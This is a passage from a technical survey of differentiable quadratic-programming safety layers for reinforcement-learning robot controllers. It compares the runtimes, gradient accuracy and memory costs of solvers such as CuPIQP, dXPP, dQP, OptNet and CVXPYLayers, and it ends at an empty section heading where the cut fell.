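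Real layers are much slower. *PoSafeNet* (2026) reports a test in which a wheeled robot with two action components had to avoid three obstacles over about 360 steps. A plain network took 0.028 seconds for the whole run. One with a QP layer built on qpth took 6.57 seconds, or about 18 milliseconds per step, even though three constraints require hardly any arithmetic. Enforcing the constraints one after another with short formulas took 0.28 seconds.

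*SafeMind* (2026), a controller for four-legged robots, has 12 action components and at most 8 constraints. The average solve took about 1.3 milliseconds on the robot's onboard computer. The paper's complexity formula gives about 2,900 operations, and even 20 times that number would take less than 0.06 milliseconds at a billion operations per second. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter et al., 2025) reports that a projection made training 4.5 to 5.1 times slower even on a pendulum with a single action component.

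Some of the added time is spent converting the optimisation problem into the standard form that a solver accepts. CVXPYLayers, a widely used package, does this conversion for users, who can write the problem in nearly mathematical notation. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019), which introduced the package, reports that conversion used to take 12 to 19 milliseconds on two test problems. Storing the conversion as a sparse matrix and multiplying it by the new parameters each time cut this to about 1.4 milliseconds.

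A solver on a GPU has a different overhead because the CPU has to launch each kernel, a short program that runs in parallel on many numbers. In NVIDIA's *Getting Started with CUDA Graphs*, a kernel that ran for 2.9 microseconds took 9.6 microseconds in total when the CPU waited for it to finish before launching the next. Queuing the kernels without waiting reduced the total to 3.8 microseconds per kernel. Recording 20 kernels as a CUDA graph, which the CPU launches with one command, reduced it to 3.4. An iterative solver's work is harder to queue this way if the CPU must check for convergence after every iteration.

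Relaunching a recorded graph has since come to take less CPU time. According to NVIDIA's *Constant Time Launch for Straight-Line CUDA Graphs and Other Performance Enhancements*, relaunching a simple sequence of kernels now takes the CPU about 2.5 microseconds plus 1 nanosecond per kernel, whereas each kernel used to add 200 nanoseconds.

Moving data between the CPU and GPU adds further delays. Healey and colleagues call these transfers a long-standing limitation of CVXPYLayers, which computed derivatives only on the CPU. If the policy network runs on the GPU, each update has to copy its outputs or gradients to the CPU and back.

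A rough calculation for the layer with 30 constraints shows how much these overheads can matter. It assumes that a GPU solver launches 50 kernels per iteration and runs one batch for the current actions and one for the next actions:

| Cost | Per update | Per million updates |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for 512 QPs on the GPU | 0.3 ms | 5 minutes |
| Launching 2,000 kernels, at 10 microseconds each | 20 ms | 5.6 hours |
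| Converting 512 problems one by one, at 1.4 ms each | 0.72 s | 8.3 days |

A GPU solver such as qpth spends time launching kernels but doesn't need to convert the problem from mathematical notation. CVXPYLayers spends time on that conversion, though it can spread the work over several CPU threads. In either case, halving the solver's arithmetic would barely shorten training.

Compiled code can avoid much of this overhead. Yun and colleagues compiled their whole policy, including the network and the simulated backup controller. With two action components and 89 inequalities, the policy chose an action in 0.34 milliseconds, while the qpth layer took 18 milliseconds with three constraints. The hardware differed, so compilation doesn't explain the whole gap. Training took about 4 hours for this task and 12 to 13 hours for the quadrotor. One version of the method first had to learn its backup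 controller, which added 14 minutes for this task and 40 minutes for the quadrotor. Wang and colleagues go further by replacing the solver with a formula.

### Large batches

Launching a kernel takes the CPU about the same time whether the kernel processes one QP or a thousand, so a larger batch reduces the launch overhead per problem. Amos and Kolter compared qpth with Gurobi, a commercial solver that handled the problems separately on a CPU. For 128 QPs, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, qpth took 0.18 seconds and Gurobi took 4.7 seconds.

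The advantage stops growing once the batch keeps the whole GPU busy. After that, doubling the batch roughly doubles the time, and the useful measure is throughput, the number of QPs solved per second.

Solve time also depends on the slowest QP in the batch, because the update cannot start until every QP has a solution. If 511 QPs converge in 10 iterations and one needs 40, the solver has to run 40 iterations. If one QP in a thousand is this hard, a batch of 512 has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 4,096 has a 98% chance. An infeasible QP can take even longer, because a solver that does not detect the infeasibility runs to its iteration limit.

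The number of iterations can change as the policy learns. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this made the time per epoch fluctuate for their own solver, though it usually fell and stabilized as training progressed. A timing from the first few minutes may therefore not represent the whole run.

### Large problems

Factorising the matrix takes most of the time once the matrix is large, and doubling the number of rows multiplies the work by eight. With 1,000 rows, running 20 iterations on each of 512 QPs takes about 10 trillion operations, or 10 seconds per update at a trillion operations per second. In 2017, Amos and Kolter put the practical limit for their dense solver below 1,000 dimensions, and much lower for real-time use.

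Few safety layers for a single robot are this large, but layers for many robots can be, since each pair of robots may need its own constraint. Most entries of the constraint matrix are then zero, because each constraint involves only two robots. A sparse solver skips the zeros, so its running time may grow much more slowly than the cube of the problem size.

Large problems also benefit from reusing work between solves. In *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, Xu and Teng (2026) trained a network to forecast electricity demand and supply for a test grid with 118 nodes, using the cost of the resulting 24-hour schedule as the loss. Their package keeps the solver's workspace from one solve to the next and removes inactive constraints before the backward pass. It was 2.3 to 3.6 times faster than CVXPYLayers when both used the same solvers.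 With the best solver, an epoch took 9.55 minutes instead of 38.65. Peak memory roughly halved.

### CuPIQP: measurements on a GPU

*CuPIQP* (Song, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed breakdowns of the overhead a QP layer adds to training. CuPIQP is an interior-point solver for batches of QPs on a GPU. It groups many small operations into a few kernels and, where possible, records an iteration as a CUDA graph and replays it. The solver checks convergence separately for each QP, freezes a QP's answer once it converges, and stops when every QP has finished or it reaches the iteration limit.

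It comes in three versions. The dense version uses a matrix with one row per variable, like M above. The sparse version skips zeros. The multistage version is for plans over several time steps and uses the fact that each step's variables interact directly only with those of neighbouring steps.

All tests ran on an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 with 32 GB of memory and an Intel Ultra 9 285K processor, in double precision. Song and colleagues compared CuPIQP with two other differentiable GPU solvers, Moreau and qpax (by Tracy and Manchester). They also ran two CPU solvers, PIQP and HPIPM, on eight processor cores. The solvers had to reach an absolute tolerance of 0.000001, except qpax, which got a looser tolerance of 0.0001 because it had trouble converging. The timings exclude setup and compilation, which happen only once per training run.

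The first five tests involved no learning. In four, the QP chose small changes in joint angles to move a robot's hands or feet towards target positions. The robots were a Franka arm, the two-armed ALOHA robot, and a Unitree G1 humanoid with and without hands. In the fifth, the QP controlled the G1's whole body and had 76 variables, 47 equality constraints and 20 inequality constraints, plus bounds. Batches ranged from 64 to 16,384 QPs.

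CuPIQP's sparse version was up to 18.8 times faster than Moreau. The two needed similar numbers of iterations, so the speedup came from faster iterations. On small batches, PIQP on the CPU was faster than CuPIQP in all five tests. In batches of 16,384 QPs, CuPIQP was 1.3 to 4.3 times faster than PIQP on the four joint-angle tasks. In the largest batches, qpax failed to solve 56 problems for the G1 and 215 for the G1 with hands.

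The training test used a Crazyflie quadrotor flying a figure of eight. Its controller used model predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions, executes the first, then plans again. Each plan covered one second in 20 steps. The state had 12 components, and each action set the thrusts of the four rotors. The algorithm learned 12 weights that set the penalty on errors in each component of the state.

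Each update simulated a batch of two-second flights, with 40 control steps per flight. Each step required one batched solve, and the solves had to run in sequence because each plan depends on where the previous action took the drone. Gradients passed back through all 40 solves and the simulator. After 60 updates with 256 flights each, the typical position error on new flights fell from 187 to 55 millimetres with all five differentiable solvers. Their losses were nearly the same at each update, so the solvers differed mainly in speed.

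The table gives the seconds per update for forward solves, backward passes and everything else, in that order:

| Solver | 64 flights | 256 flights | 1,024 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuPIQP, multistage | 0.43 / 0.04 / 0.25 | 0.91 / 0.07 / 0.25 | 2.88 / 0.18 / 0.26 |
| CuPIQP, sparse | 0.72 / 0.06 / 0.25 | 1.74 / 0.12 / 0.26 | 5.28 / 0.30 / 0.27 |
| CuPIQP, dense | 1.37 / 0.09 / 0.26 | 3.83 / 0.25 / 0.27 | 14.26 / 0.92 / 0.29 |
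| qpax | 2.27 / 0.12 / 0.27 | 5.14 / 0.24 / 0.34 | 18.03 / 0.74 / 0.34 |
| Moreau | 2.89 / 0.38 / 0.26 | 8.79 / 1.16 / 0.27 | 35.18 / 4.20 / 0.28 |

Forward solves took 60% to 94% of the total time. CuPIQP's backward pass took only 5% to 6%, roughly what we would expect if the forward solve runs about 15 iterations and the backward pass takes as much work as one. The backward pass's share depends on the software. On the largest portfolio problem in the section on gradients, dQP spent nearly all its time on the backward pass.

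The time for everything else hardly changed with the batch size, which suggests that it is mostly fixed overhead. In the forward solves, larger batches used the GPU more fully. With the multistage version, the average time per QP fell from 168 microseconds at 64 flights to 89 at 256 and 70 at 1,024. HPIPM, which runs on the CPU and cannot compute gradients, took 0.21, 0.79 and 3.13 seconds for the same forward solves, so it was faster than the GPU except in the largest batch.

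These QPs are much larger than a one-step safety correction. A plan with four thrusts at each of 20 steps has 80 action variables, plus slack variables that keep the problem solvable, while a safety layer for the same drone has four. Arithmetic that grows with the cube of the number of variables is 8,000 times greater for 80 variables than for four. A safety layer would spend much less time on arithmetic and a larger share of its time on launches, so the percentages in the table don't apply to it directly.

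### Memory over long rollouts

The backward pass takes little compute when it can reuse the factors from the forward pass, but the factors have to stay in memory until it runs. This is rarely a problem in an actor-critic update, because each sample passes through the layer once and the algorithm can discard the factors after the update. When training differentiates through a simulator, the backward pass starts only after the last time step, so memory has to hold the factors from every step at once.

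The quadrotor layer with four action components and 110 inequalities has a full KKT matrix with 114 rows. Storing the matrix's factors in double precision takes about 104 kilobytes per state. That adds up to 27 megabytes for a batch of 256 states and 27 gigabytes for 256 flights of 1,000 steps, which is most of the memory on the GPU that Song and colleagues used.

The alternative is to store only each QP's coefficients and solution, and to rebuild and factorise the matrix during the backward pass. For this layer, that takes about 5 kilobytes per QP, or 1.4 gigabytes for the same flights. The extra factorisation adds little work compared with the dozen or more in the forward solve. Song and colleagues used this method for the quadrotor training, so their backward times already include the extra factorisations.

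### Measuring the cost

The layer's share of training time is worth checking before changing the solver. In the experiments in *SHAPO* (2026), a method for safe exploration, simulating the environment took most of the time, so slowing each update from 4 seconds to 5.5 had little effect on the total. If a safety layer takes 20% of the time, even an instantaneous solver would make training only 1.25 times faster.

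A short profile can find the cause:

1. Run the code a few times to finish any compilation, then time complete training steps with an ordinary clock. Wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock, because the CPU can run ahead of it.
2. Repeat the timing on the same stored data with the layer returning the proposed action unchanged. The difference is what the layer adds to an update. Time data collection separately.
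3. Split the layer's time into problem conversion, data transfers, the forward solve and the backward pass.
4. Double the batch size. If the layer's time barely changes, fixed overheads dominate. If it doubles, the GPU is full or the software is handling the problems one at a time.
5. Add constraints that are never active. If the time barely changes, a solver with less arithmetic will not help much.
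6. Record the median and maximum number of iterations in each batch, early and late in training. A large gap means that a few hard problems are holding up the rest.
7. Measure peak memory at the full rollout length, since a short test can hide a shortage.

If overheads dominate, a timeline of CPU and GPU activity shows where they arise. NVIDIA's guide to its profiler, Nsight Systems, explains how to read one. Gaps between kernels mean that the GPU is waiting, often for the CPU to launch more work, and copies between the CPU and GPU appear as separate events. The profiler adds a little time to each event, which matters when kernels last only a few microseconds, so the final comparison should use wall-clock time measured with the profiler off.

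## Faster solvers that keep the exact projection

Every method in this section is meant to compute the same action as before, which is (1.5, 0.5) for the robot with wall 1 and (1.2, 0.8) with both walls. The methods differ in speed and in how they compute the gradient. Many of the published speedups were measured on problems with thousands of unknowns, so they are little evidence of the speedup for a layer with four.

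### CVXPYLayers and its GPU replacements

CVXPYLayers is convenient because it converts the user's formulas into a solver's standard form and computes the gradient. Users can add a constraint, such as a wall or a torque limit, with a line of code and don't have to rederive the gradient by hand.

The conversion is also why CVXPYLayers is often slow. It turns every problem into a cone program, which has a linear objective, whereas a projection has a quadratic one. The package therefore adds an unknown t, minimises t, and requires ½‖u − û‖² ≤ t. This turns the robot's QP, with two unknowns and two straight constraints, into a problem with three unknowns and a curved constraint, which solvers written specially for QPs can't handle. The conversion itself and the transfers between CPU and GPU, described in the previous section, add more time.

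The slowdown from using CVXPYLayers can be modest on small problems but is severe on large ones. In tests in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, it was about as fast as OptNet's solver, qpth, on a batch of 128 dense QPs and about five times faster on a sparse problem. Zhao and colleagues compared it with their own GPU layer, SPO, on a portfolio problem with 5,000 assets. One forward and backward pass took 3.55 seconds with CVXPYLayers and 26 milliseconds with SPO. The backward pass alone took over 2 seconds with CVXPYLayers and 1 millisecond with SPO. SPO's CPU version was 23 times faster than CVXPYLayers, so most of the speedup came from better software rather than the GPU.

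Healey and colleagues' package, diffqcp, keeps the general cone form but allows a quadratic objective and computes the derivative on the GPU. On a large test problem, each training iteration took 44 seconds with diffqcp and 97 seconds with the older cone-program method. The two runs differed in solver, problem form and hardware, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new gradient code.

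### Any solver, with a gradient from the active constraints

The Jacobian of the projection, I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A, depends only on the rows of the active constraints, not on how the solver found the action. Magoon, Yang and colleagues (2024) built dQP on this fact in *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers*. dQP calls one of more than 15 existing solvers, counts a constraint as active if its slack is below a small threshold, and then solves one linear system containing only the active rows. The same system supplies the multipliers if the solver didn't return them.

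Pan, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *BPQP*, turned the same calculation into a second QP. For a projection, the gradient that reaches the proposed action is the solution v of

minimise ½‖v − g‖² subject to Av = 0

where g is the incoming gradient and A again holds only the active rows. For wall 1 and g = (1, 0), the closest vector whose components add up to zero is (0.5, −0.5), which matches the earlier result. The backward pass is therefore a projection too, and an easier one, because it has no inequalities. BPQP gives both passes to OSQP, a widely used open-source solver.

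On random QPs with 500 variables, 100 equality constraints and 100 inequality constraints, BPQP took 57 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes combined, compared with 187 for OptNet and 472 for a CVXPY-based layer. With 10 variables, the times were 0.2, 7 and 33 milliseconds, respectively. When Pan and colleagues trained a network to choose among 500 assets, an epoch took 7.7 minutes with BPQP and 21.2 with OptNet.

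Magoon and colleagues tested dQP on 129 problems from the Maros–Mészáros set, a standard collection of difficult QPs. dQP solved all of them, while OptNet solved 38 and CVXPYLayers 17. But dQP used the best-ranked solver for each problem, while OptNet and CVXPYLayers each used only their own, so the test mainly shows how much the choice of solver matters on hard problems.

### dXPP: a penalty used only for the gradient

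dXPP, a layer by Linghu and colleagues, also allows any QP solver in the forward pass. It replaces the constraints with a penalty only when computing the gradient, so the executed action still comes from the QP with hard constraints.

The idea starts from the penalty that the section on infeasible QPs described: a charge proportional to the violation, α·max(aᵢu − bᵢ, 0), gives the same solution as the constraint if α is larger than every multiplier. The solver has just returned the multipliers, so dXPP sets α to ten times the largest. This penalty has a kink at the boundary, where it has no second derivative. dXPP therefore replaces max(t, 0) with the softplus function

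p(t) = δ log(1 + exp(t/δ))

which rounds off the kink over a width of about δ. At t = 0 its second derivative is 1/(4δ), so a small δ means a very sharp bend.

The backward pass then needs only the second derivative of the penalised objective at the solution. For a projection, leaving out the inactive constraints as the software does, this is

H = I + (α/4δ) Σ aᵢᵀaᵢ

and the gradient for the proposed action is the solution v of Hv = g. H has one row per action component, however many constraints there are. It is also positive definite, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, so the fast and stable Cholesky factorisation applies. H has the same form as the matrix M in an interior-point method, with α/4δ in place of λᵢ/sᵢ.

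For wall 1 the multiplier is 0.5, so α is 5. With the default δ = 0.000001, α/(4δ) is 1.25 million. An incoming gradient of (1, −1), along the wall, passes through unchanged. An incoming gradient of (1, 1), perpendicular to the wall, becomes (0.0000004, 0.0000004) instead of zero.

Linghu and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to the exact one as δ shrinks to zero. The theorem requires the three conditions that keep the active set fixed: an objective that curves upwards, independent active constraints and positive multipliers. The error has one part proportional to δ and another proportional to exp(−γ/δ)/δ, where γ is the smallest slack among the inactive constraints. The second part vanishes quickly once δ is much smaller than γ.

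Their proof also shows that dXPP is close to ordinary KKT differentiation, because it rewrites the system for H as the KKT system with −4δ/α added to part of the diagonal. Without the inactive constraints, this is the regularisation from the section on gradients, with ρ = 4δ/α. For wall 1, ρ is 0.0000008. dXPP's practical contribution is that it makes ρ depend on the multipliers and eliminates the multipliers from the system, which leaves a smaller matrix.

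dXPP still returns a gradient at points where the exact derivative doesn't exist, but solver noise can change its value. If the network outputs (1.5, 0.5), exactly on the boundary, the multiplier is zero, α is zero and H is the identity, so the gradient (1, 1) passes through unchanged. If the solver returns a multiplier of 0.0000001 instead, dXPP turns the same gradient into (0.67, 0.67). Both results lie within the range of the two one-sided derivatives.

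### Gradient errors and runtimes

On random QPs, dXPP's gradient differed from dQP's by about 2 parts in 10 million with 10 variables and 5 parts in 10,000 with 5,000 variables. Choosing δ in proportion to the scale of the problem cut the larger difference to about 3 parts in 10 million. Making δ too small increased the error. With 1,000 variables, reducing the scale factor for δ to a hundredth of its best value made the error sixty times larger, because H became harder to solve accurately. In a separate test, networks trained to solve Sudoku with dXPP, dQP or OptNet had nearly the same learning curves.

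The runtimes come from two families of projections and one portfolio problem. The simplex task finds the closest vector whose components are non-negative and add up to one. The chain task moves 100 points as little as possible so that neighbours differ by at most 1 in each coordinate. The portfolio task plans trades in seven funds over a horizon of up to 200 days. dXPP and dQP both used Gurobi for the forward pass. Each cell gives the backward and total times in milliseconds:

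| Problem | dXPP | dQP | OptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, 20 unknowns | 0.72 / 5.01 | 0.82 / 5.55 | 0.54 / 5.47 |
| Simplex, 10,000 | 1.51 / 46 | 10.0 / 57 | 2,647 / 34,122 |
| Simplex, 1,000,000 | 226 / 5,212 | 951 / 6,103 | – |
| Chain, 10,000 | 7.0 / 215 | 17.1 / 226 | 12,873 / 235,462 |
| Chain, 1,000,000 | 333 / 29,306 | 3,071 / 32,201 | – |
| Portfolio, horizon 10 | 1.7 / 11.9 | 17.7 / 27.5 | 3.2 / 35.3 |
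| Portfolio, horizon 200 | 114 / 978 | 39,106 / 40,066 | 606 / 10,978 |

On the largest chain, dXPP's backward pass was nine times faster than dQP's, but the total time fell by only 9% because Gurobi took almost all of it. On the portfolio problem, dXPP was 41 times faster than dQP overall and 11 times faster than OptNet.

Matrix size explains only part of that gap. At horizon 200 the QP has 2,800 unknowns and 6,000 constraints. Even with every constraint active, dQP would factorise a matrix with 8,800 rows, which takes about 60 times as much arithmetic as factorising dXPP's 2,800-row matrix. The measured backward passes differ by a factor of 343, so the way the software builds and solves the dense system probably matters too.

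The convergence theorem doesn't cover the portfolio problem either. Half of the problem's unknowns measure the size of each trade and don't appear in the quadratic part of the objective, so the objective is flat in those directions. The condition on multipliers can also fail, as noted in the section on gradients. Linghu and colleagues measured only runtimes for this problem, not the accuracy of the gradients.

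### Why papers disagree about the slow pass

At portfolio horizon 200, the backward pass takes 98% of dQP's time, 12% of dXPP's and 6% of OptNet's. Timing one method therefore doesn't show whether differentiation is the bottleneck in another.

The backward pass's share of the total time also depends on how long the forward pass takes. OptNet's backward pass was five times slower than dXPP's but took a smaller share, because OptNet's forward pass took 10 seconds and dXPP's took less than one. The same thing happened on the 24 Maros–Mészáros problems that every layer tested by Magoon and colleagues, except CVXPYLayers, could solve. dQP averaged 10 milliseconds forward and 83 backward, while OptNet averaged 9.2 seconds forward and 0.56 seconds backward. dQP's backward pass was nearly seven times faster than OptNet's, although it took most of dQP's time.

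A faster forward solver makes the backward pass a larger share of the total time. Papers that start from a commercial solver therefore tend to report that gradients are slow to compute, while papers that start from a solver written in PyTorch tend to report the opposite. The backward pass also takes longer when it can't reuse the matrix factors from the forward pass. When Pan and colleagues ran a version of BPQP that kept the same forward solver but inverted the full KKT matrix directly, the backward pass took 303 of 350 milliseconds on problems with 500 variables. To decide what to improve, a designer needs the time of each pass in milliseconds, measured on problems of the size the policy will use.

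### Operator splitting

Interior-point methods factorise a new matrix at every iteration. Operator splitting avoids this by dividing the problem into two easier parts and alternating between them. Douglas–Rachford splitting, for example, minimises a sum of two functions through steps that each minimise one function while staying close to the current point (*LMI-Net*, 2026). OSQP uses a closely related method, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM).

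For a projection, one part is the squared distance and the other is the set of limits. ADMM gives the limits their own variable z, which should end up equal to Au, and keeps a running total y of the disagreement. In a simple version, each iteration does three things:

1. Solve (I + AᵀA)u = û + Aᵀ(z − y) for u.
2. Set each zᵢ to the smaller of bᵢ and aᵢu + yᵢ.
3. Add Au − z to y.

The matrix in step 1 never changes, so the solver factorises it once. For wall 1, starting from z = 2 and y = 0, the first action is (1.67, 0.67), which exceeds the limit by 0.33. The excess then shrinks by a factor of three each iteration, to 0.11, then 0.04, while y approaches the multiplier, 0.5. The excess falls below 0.000001 after 13 iterations.

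The solver converges to a fixed point, which another iteration would leave unchanged, and differentiating that condition gives the gradient. Near the solution for wall 1, each iteration replaces y with y/3 + (û₁ + û₂ − 2)/3. Setting the new y equal to the old one and differentiating gives dy = (dû₁ + dû₂)/2. Since u = û − (y, y), the safe action changes by (dû₁ − dû₂)/2 in the first component and by the opposite amount in the second, matching the result from the KKT conditions. SCQPTH, a PyTorch version of OSQP, differentiates at the fixed point in this way. *Pinet* (2025), a projection layer built on Douglas–Rachford splitting, also uses implicit differentiation, and chooses the split to suit the structure of a projection.

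Alt-Diff instead updates an estimate of the derivative alongside the solution. In the example, its successive estimates of the derivative of y would be 0.33, 0.44 and 0.48, approaching 0.5 at the same rate as y converges. Stopping early therefore gives an approximate action and an approximate gradient. Alt-Diff can be slow with many constraints. On the problem with 500 assets, Pan and colleagues found it hard to meet a tolerance that satisfied all 500 inequalities, and an epoch took 588 minutes.

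Speed depends on the software as much as the algorithm. For a simplex projection with 20 unknowns, Magoon and colleagues measured 14.75 milliseconds for SCQPTH and 0.32 milliseconds for BPQP. Both use OSQP's method, but BPQP calls the original compiled OSQP solver.

### Warm starts

A robot that acts 20 times a second solves nearly the same QP each time, so the solver can start from the previous solution instead of from scratch (a warm start).

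Suppose the robot near wall 1 executes (1.5, 0.5) for 0.05 seconds. The limit on u₁ + u₂ falls from 2 to 1.9, and the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If ADMM starts from y = 0.5, it needs 11 iterations to reach the same accuracy as before, compared with 13 from y = 0. Each iteration removes a fixed fraction of the error, so starting 11 times closer to the new multiplier saves only two iterations. With a looser tolerance, the saving would be a larger share of the total.

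An active-set solver gains more. It guesses which constraints are active, solves a linear system for the action, and revises the guess if the answer breaks a constraint or has a negative multiplier. In the example, the previous guess, wall 1 alone, is still right, so the solver needs to solve only one linear system.

Interior-point methods are hard to warm-start because they divide by each constraint's slack, which is zero for constraints that are active at the old solution. Rojas and colleagues left these solvers out of their warm-start tests for this reason. Their solver, ODYN, allows points outside the safe set during the solve, and warm-starting cut its iteration count by a larger proportion than it did for OSQP or the robotics solver ProxQP.

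Zhao and colleagues show that interior-point methods can benefit from starting at the previous solution if the solver first moves it slightly back into the interior. On a QP with 1,000 assets, the solver needed 5 iterations instead of 10 after a 0.01% change in the expected returns, and 8 after a 1% change. The saving disappeared when the change was as large as the returns.

Warm starts suit data collection, where the solver can start from the solution at the previous step of each robot or simulated environment. A batch drawn at random from stored data has no such previous solution. The training code could store the last solution with each sample, but the policy may have changed a great deal by the time that sample is drawn again.

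### The price of a loose tolerance

Stopping a solver early saves time but leaves a small constraint violation. After five ADMM iterations, the robot's action exceeds the limit for wall 1 by 0.004. If this happened at every step, h₁ would settle at −0.004, leaving the robot 3 millimetres past the line.

The effect on the gradient is less predictable, because the gradient depends on which constraints count as active. Suppose an interior-point solver stops at (1.49995, 0.49995), just inside wall 1. The action is wrong by less than a tenth of a millimetre per second, but the constraint has 0.0001 of slack. With an activity threshold of 0.00001, the layer treats the wall as inactive, and a gradient of (1, 1) passes through unchanged when it should become zero. Linghu and colleagues used this threshold for both dQP and dXPP, but ran Gurobi with a tolerance of 0.000001, ten times smaller, which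 makes this mistake less likely.

When the layer identifies the active constraints correctly, the gradient can be exact even if the action is only approximate. In the example from the section on gradients, an unconverged solution made the full KKT system return (−0.17, −0.17) instead of zero. The formula that uses only the active rows would return exactly zero, because it contains neither the action nor the multiplier. Computing û − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Aû − b) with the same rows also corrects the action, giving exactly (1.5, 0.5). OSQP's developers call this step polishing. The result is the true projection if it satisfies the remaining constraints and no multiplier is negative.

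A solver can return accurate actions but inaccurate gradients. In Pan and colleagues' tests, all the solvers returned nearly the same solutions, but their gradients differed more. The average cosine similarity to a high-precision reference, where 1 means the same direction, ranged from 0.99 for BPQP and OptNet, through 0.92 for the CVXPY-based layer, to 0.83 for JAXopt, another general package. Zhao and colleagues' gradients differed from finite differences by up to 5% with 5,000 assets, even at a solver tolerance of 0.00000001, though the directions agreed almost perfectly.

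Splitting methods may also fail on badly scaled problems. Rojas and colleagues tested solvers on a subset of the Maros–Mészáros set at a tolerance of 0.000001. OSQP, a splitting method, failed on 45% of the problems, compared with 11% for the interior-point solver PIQP and 10% for ODYN. Redundant constraints, which are common in safety layers, can slow OSQP even on tiny problems. On a problem with two unknowns and the constraints x₁ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≥ 0, OSQP took 75 iterations, while ODYN and PIQP took 5.

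### What helps a small safety layer

The nearest published measurements to a safety layer are simplex projections with 20 unknowns. These are the reported times per problem, in milliseconds:

| Layer | Magoon and colleagues | Linghu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| QPLayer, built on ProxQP | 0.29 | – |
| BPQP | 0.32 | – |
| dQP | 1.63 | 5.55 |
| CVXPYLayers | 1.97 | 3.15 |
| OptNet | 2.92 | 5.47 |
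| dXPP | – | 5.01 |
| SCQPTH | 14.75 | 53.40 |

The two groups used different machines, and they disagree about whether dQP or CVXPYLayers is faster. At this problem size, the ranking mostly reflects fixed overheads. Gurobi is very effective with a million unknowns, but it gives dQP and dXPP no advantage at this size.

A faster backward pass hardly helps either. dXPP's backward pass is 0.1 milliseconds faster than dQP's, out of a total of more than 5 milliseconds. Its smaller matrix isn't an advantage for a quadrotor layer with four action components and two active constraints, because dXPP would solve a four-by-four system, while the formula with AAᵀ needs only a two-by-two one.

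Solving many QPs together matters much more. If the layer solved them one after another, an update with 512 QPs would take 0.15 seconds at QPLayer's speed and 2.8 seconds at dQP's slower speed. Spreading them over eight CPU cores could make this up to eight times faster. Magoon and colleagues acknowledge that dQP doesn't yet support full parallelisation or GPUs. CuPIQP averaged 0.07 milliseconds per QP in the previous section's largest training batch, even though those QPs were much larger. It also keeps the problem data and gradients on the GPU throughout.

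Using a GPU doesn't by itself ensure this speed, as Moreau's times in the same test by Song and colleagues showed. SPO gained nothing from batching, and on QPs with 1,000 assets, solving 16 as a batch took slightly longer than solving them one at a time. Its GPU version was faster than the CPU solvers only from about 2,000 assets.

A CPU layer can also skip the solver for proposals that are already safe. Checking Aû ≤ b takes one matrix multiplication, and if the inequality holds, the action is û and the Jacobian is the identity. If a tenth of the proposals in a batch of 512 are unsafe, only about 51 QPs need solving. A batched GPU solver gains less from this because its launch overhead stays the same.

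## One-formula corrections in place of a solver

A projection onto a single linear constraint has an explicit formula, so a layer with one constraint needs neither an iterative solver nor implicit differentiation. Most robots have several constraints, and the methods below differ mainly in what they lose by keeping an explicit formula.

### Projecting onto one constraint

Write the constraint as a·u ≤ b. Stationarity gives u⋆ = û − λa. If the proposal violates the constraint, the constraint is active, and substituting u⋆ into a·u⋆ = b gives λ = (a·û − b)/‖a‖². Otherwise λ is zero. The function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), a standard component of neural networks, covers both cases:

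u⋆ = û − a · ReLU(a·û − b)/‖a‖²

For wall 1, where a is (1, 1) and b is 2, the formula turns (2, 1) into (1.5, 0.5), as before. Automatic differentiation treats the formula like any other layer and gives the same Jacobian as the KKT conditions, so the layer still removes the component of the gradient perpendicular to the wall.

### One active constraint at a time

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues used this formula as the last layer of a reinforcement-learning policy. They had no model of the system, so they ran 1,000 episodes of random actions and trained a network to predict how an action changes a measured quantity, such as the distance to a wall, over one time step. The network takes in the state and outputs the coefficients of a linear function of the action, so keeping the quantity within its limit at the next step is a linear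 constraint. In barrier terms, this constraint corresponds to κ = 1/Δt, which lets the system reach the boundary in a single step. Dalal and colleagues kept a small margin to allow for momentum.

With several constraints, their layer computes a multiplier for each one as if it were alone, then corrects only for the constraint with the largest multiplier. They assume that at most one constraint is active at the solution. They consider this reasonable for a robot among obstacles because only one obstacle is the closest. Corners caused no problems in their simulations. In the two-wall example, however, the multipliers are 0.5 for wall 1 and 0.8 for wall 2, so the layer corrects for wall 2 and returns (1.2, 1). Those components add up to 2.2, which exceeds wall 1's limit of 2.

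The rule can fail even when only one constraint is active, and the published proof does not account for this. Suppose the network proposes (2, 0.5), for which only wall 2 is active, and the designer has written wall 2's constraint as 10u₁ ≤ 12. Its multiplier is then 0.08, less than wall 1's 0.25, so the layer corrects for the wrong wall and returns (1.75, 0.25). Dividing every constraint by the length of its row prevents this. Each multiplier then equals the distance from the proposal to that constraint's boundary, and when only one constraint is active, that constraint has the largest multiplier.

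### A single constraint for stability

Sometimes one constraint expresses the whole requirement. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, wanted the state to return to a target, x = 0, under any disturbance within a known bound. Their model is ẋ = Fx + Bu + Gw, where the disturbance w is unknown but no longer than ‖Cx‖. Robust control theory supplies a matrix P that makes V = xᵀPx a Lyapunov function. This means that V is positive everywhere except at the target, and some action can always make it shrink at a required rate ν. The worst disturbance adds 2‖GᵀPx‖‖Cx‖ to the rate of change of V, so the condition is

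2xᵀP(Fx + Bu) + 2‖GᵀPx‖‖Cx‖ ≤ −ν xᵀPx

This constraint is linear in the action u, so one ReLU enforces it. If the bound on the disturbance also depends on u, the constraint is nonlinear, and Donti and colleagues use an iterative solver instead.

On a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, PPO with this layer had an average loss of 8.3, compared with 13.8 for a robust linear controller and 7.7 for PPO without the layer. Under disturbances chosen to maximise the loss, the figures were 26.5, 64.8 and 137.6, in the same order. The guarantee covers stability but not the size of the loss. On a randomly generated system, PPO with the layer had a lower loss than the linear controller in ordinary conditions (33 compared with 253) but a higher one under the worst disturbances (2,321 compared with 1,009).

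### Several constraints at once

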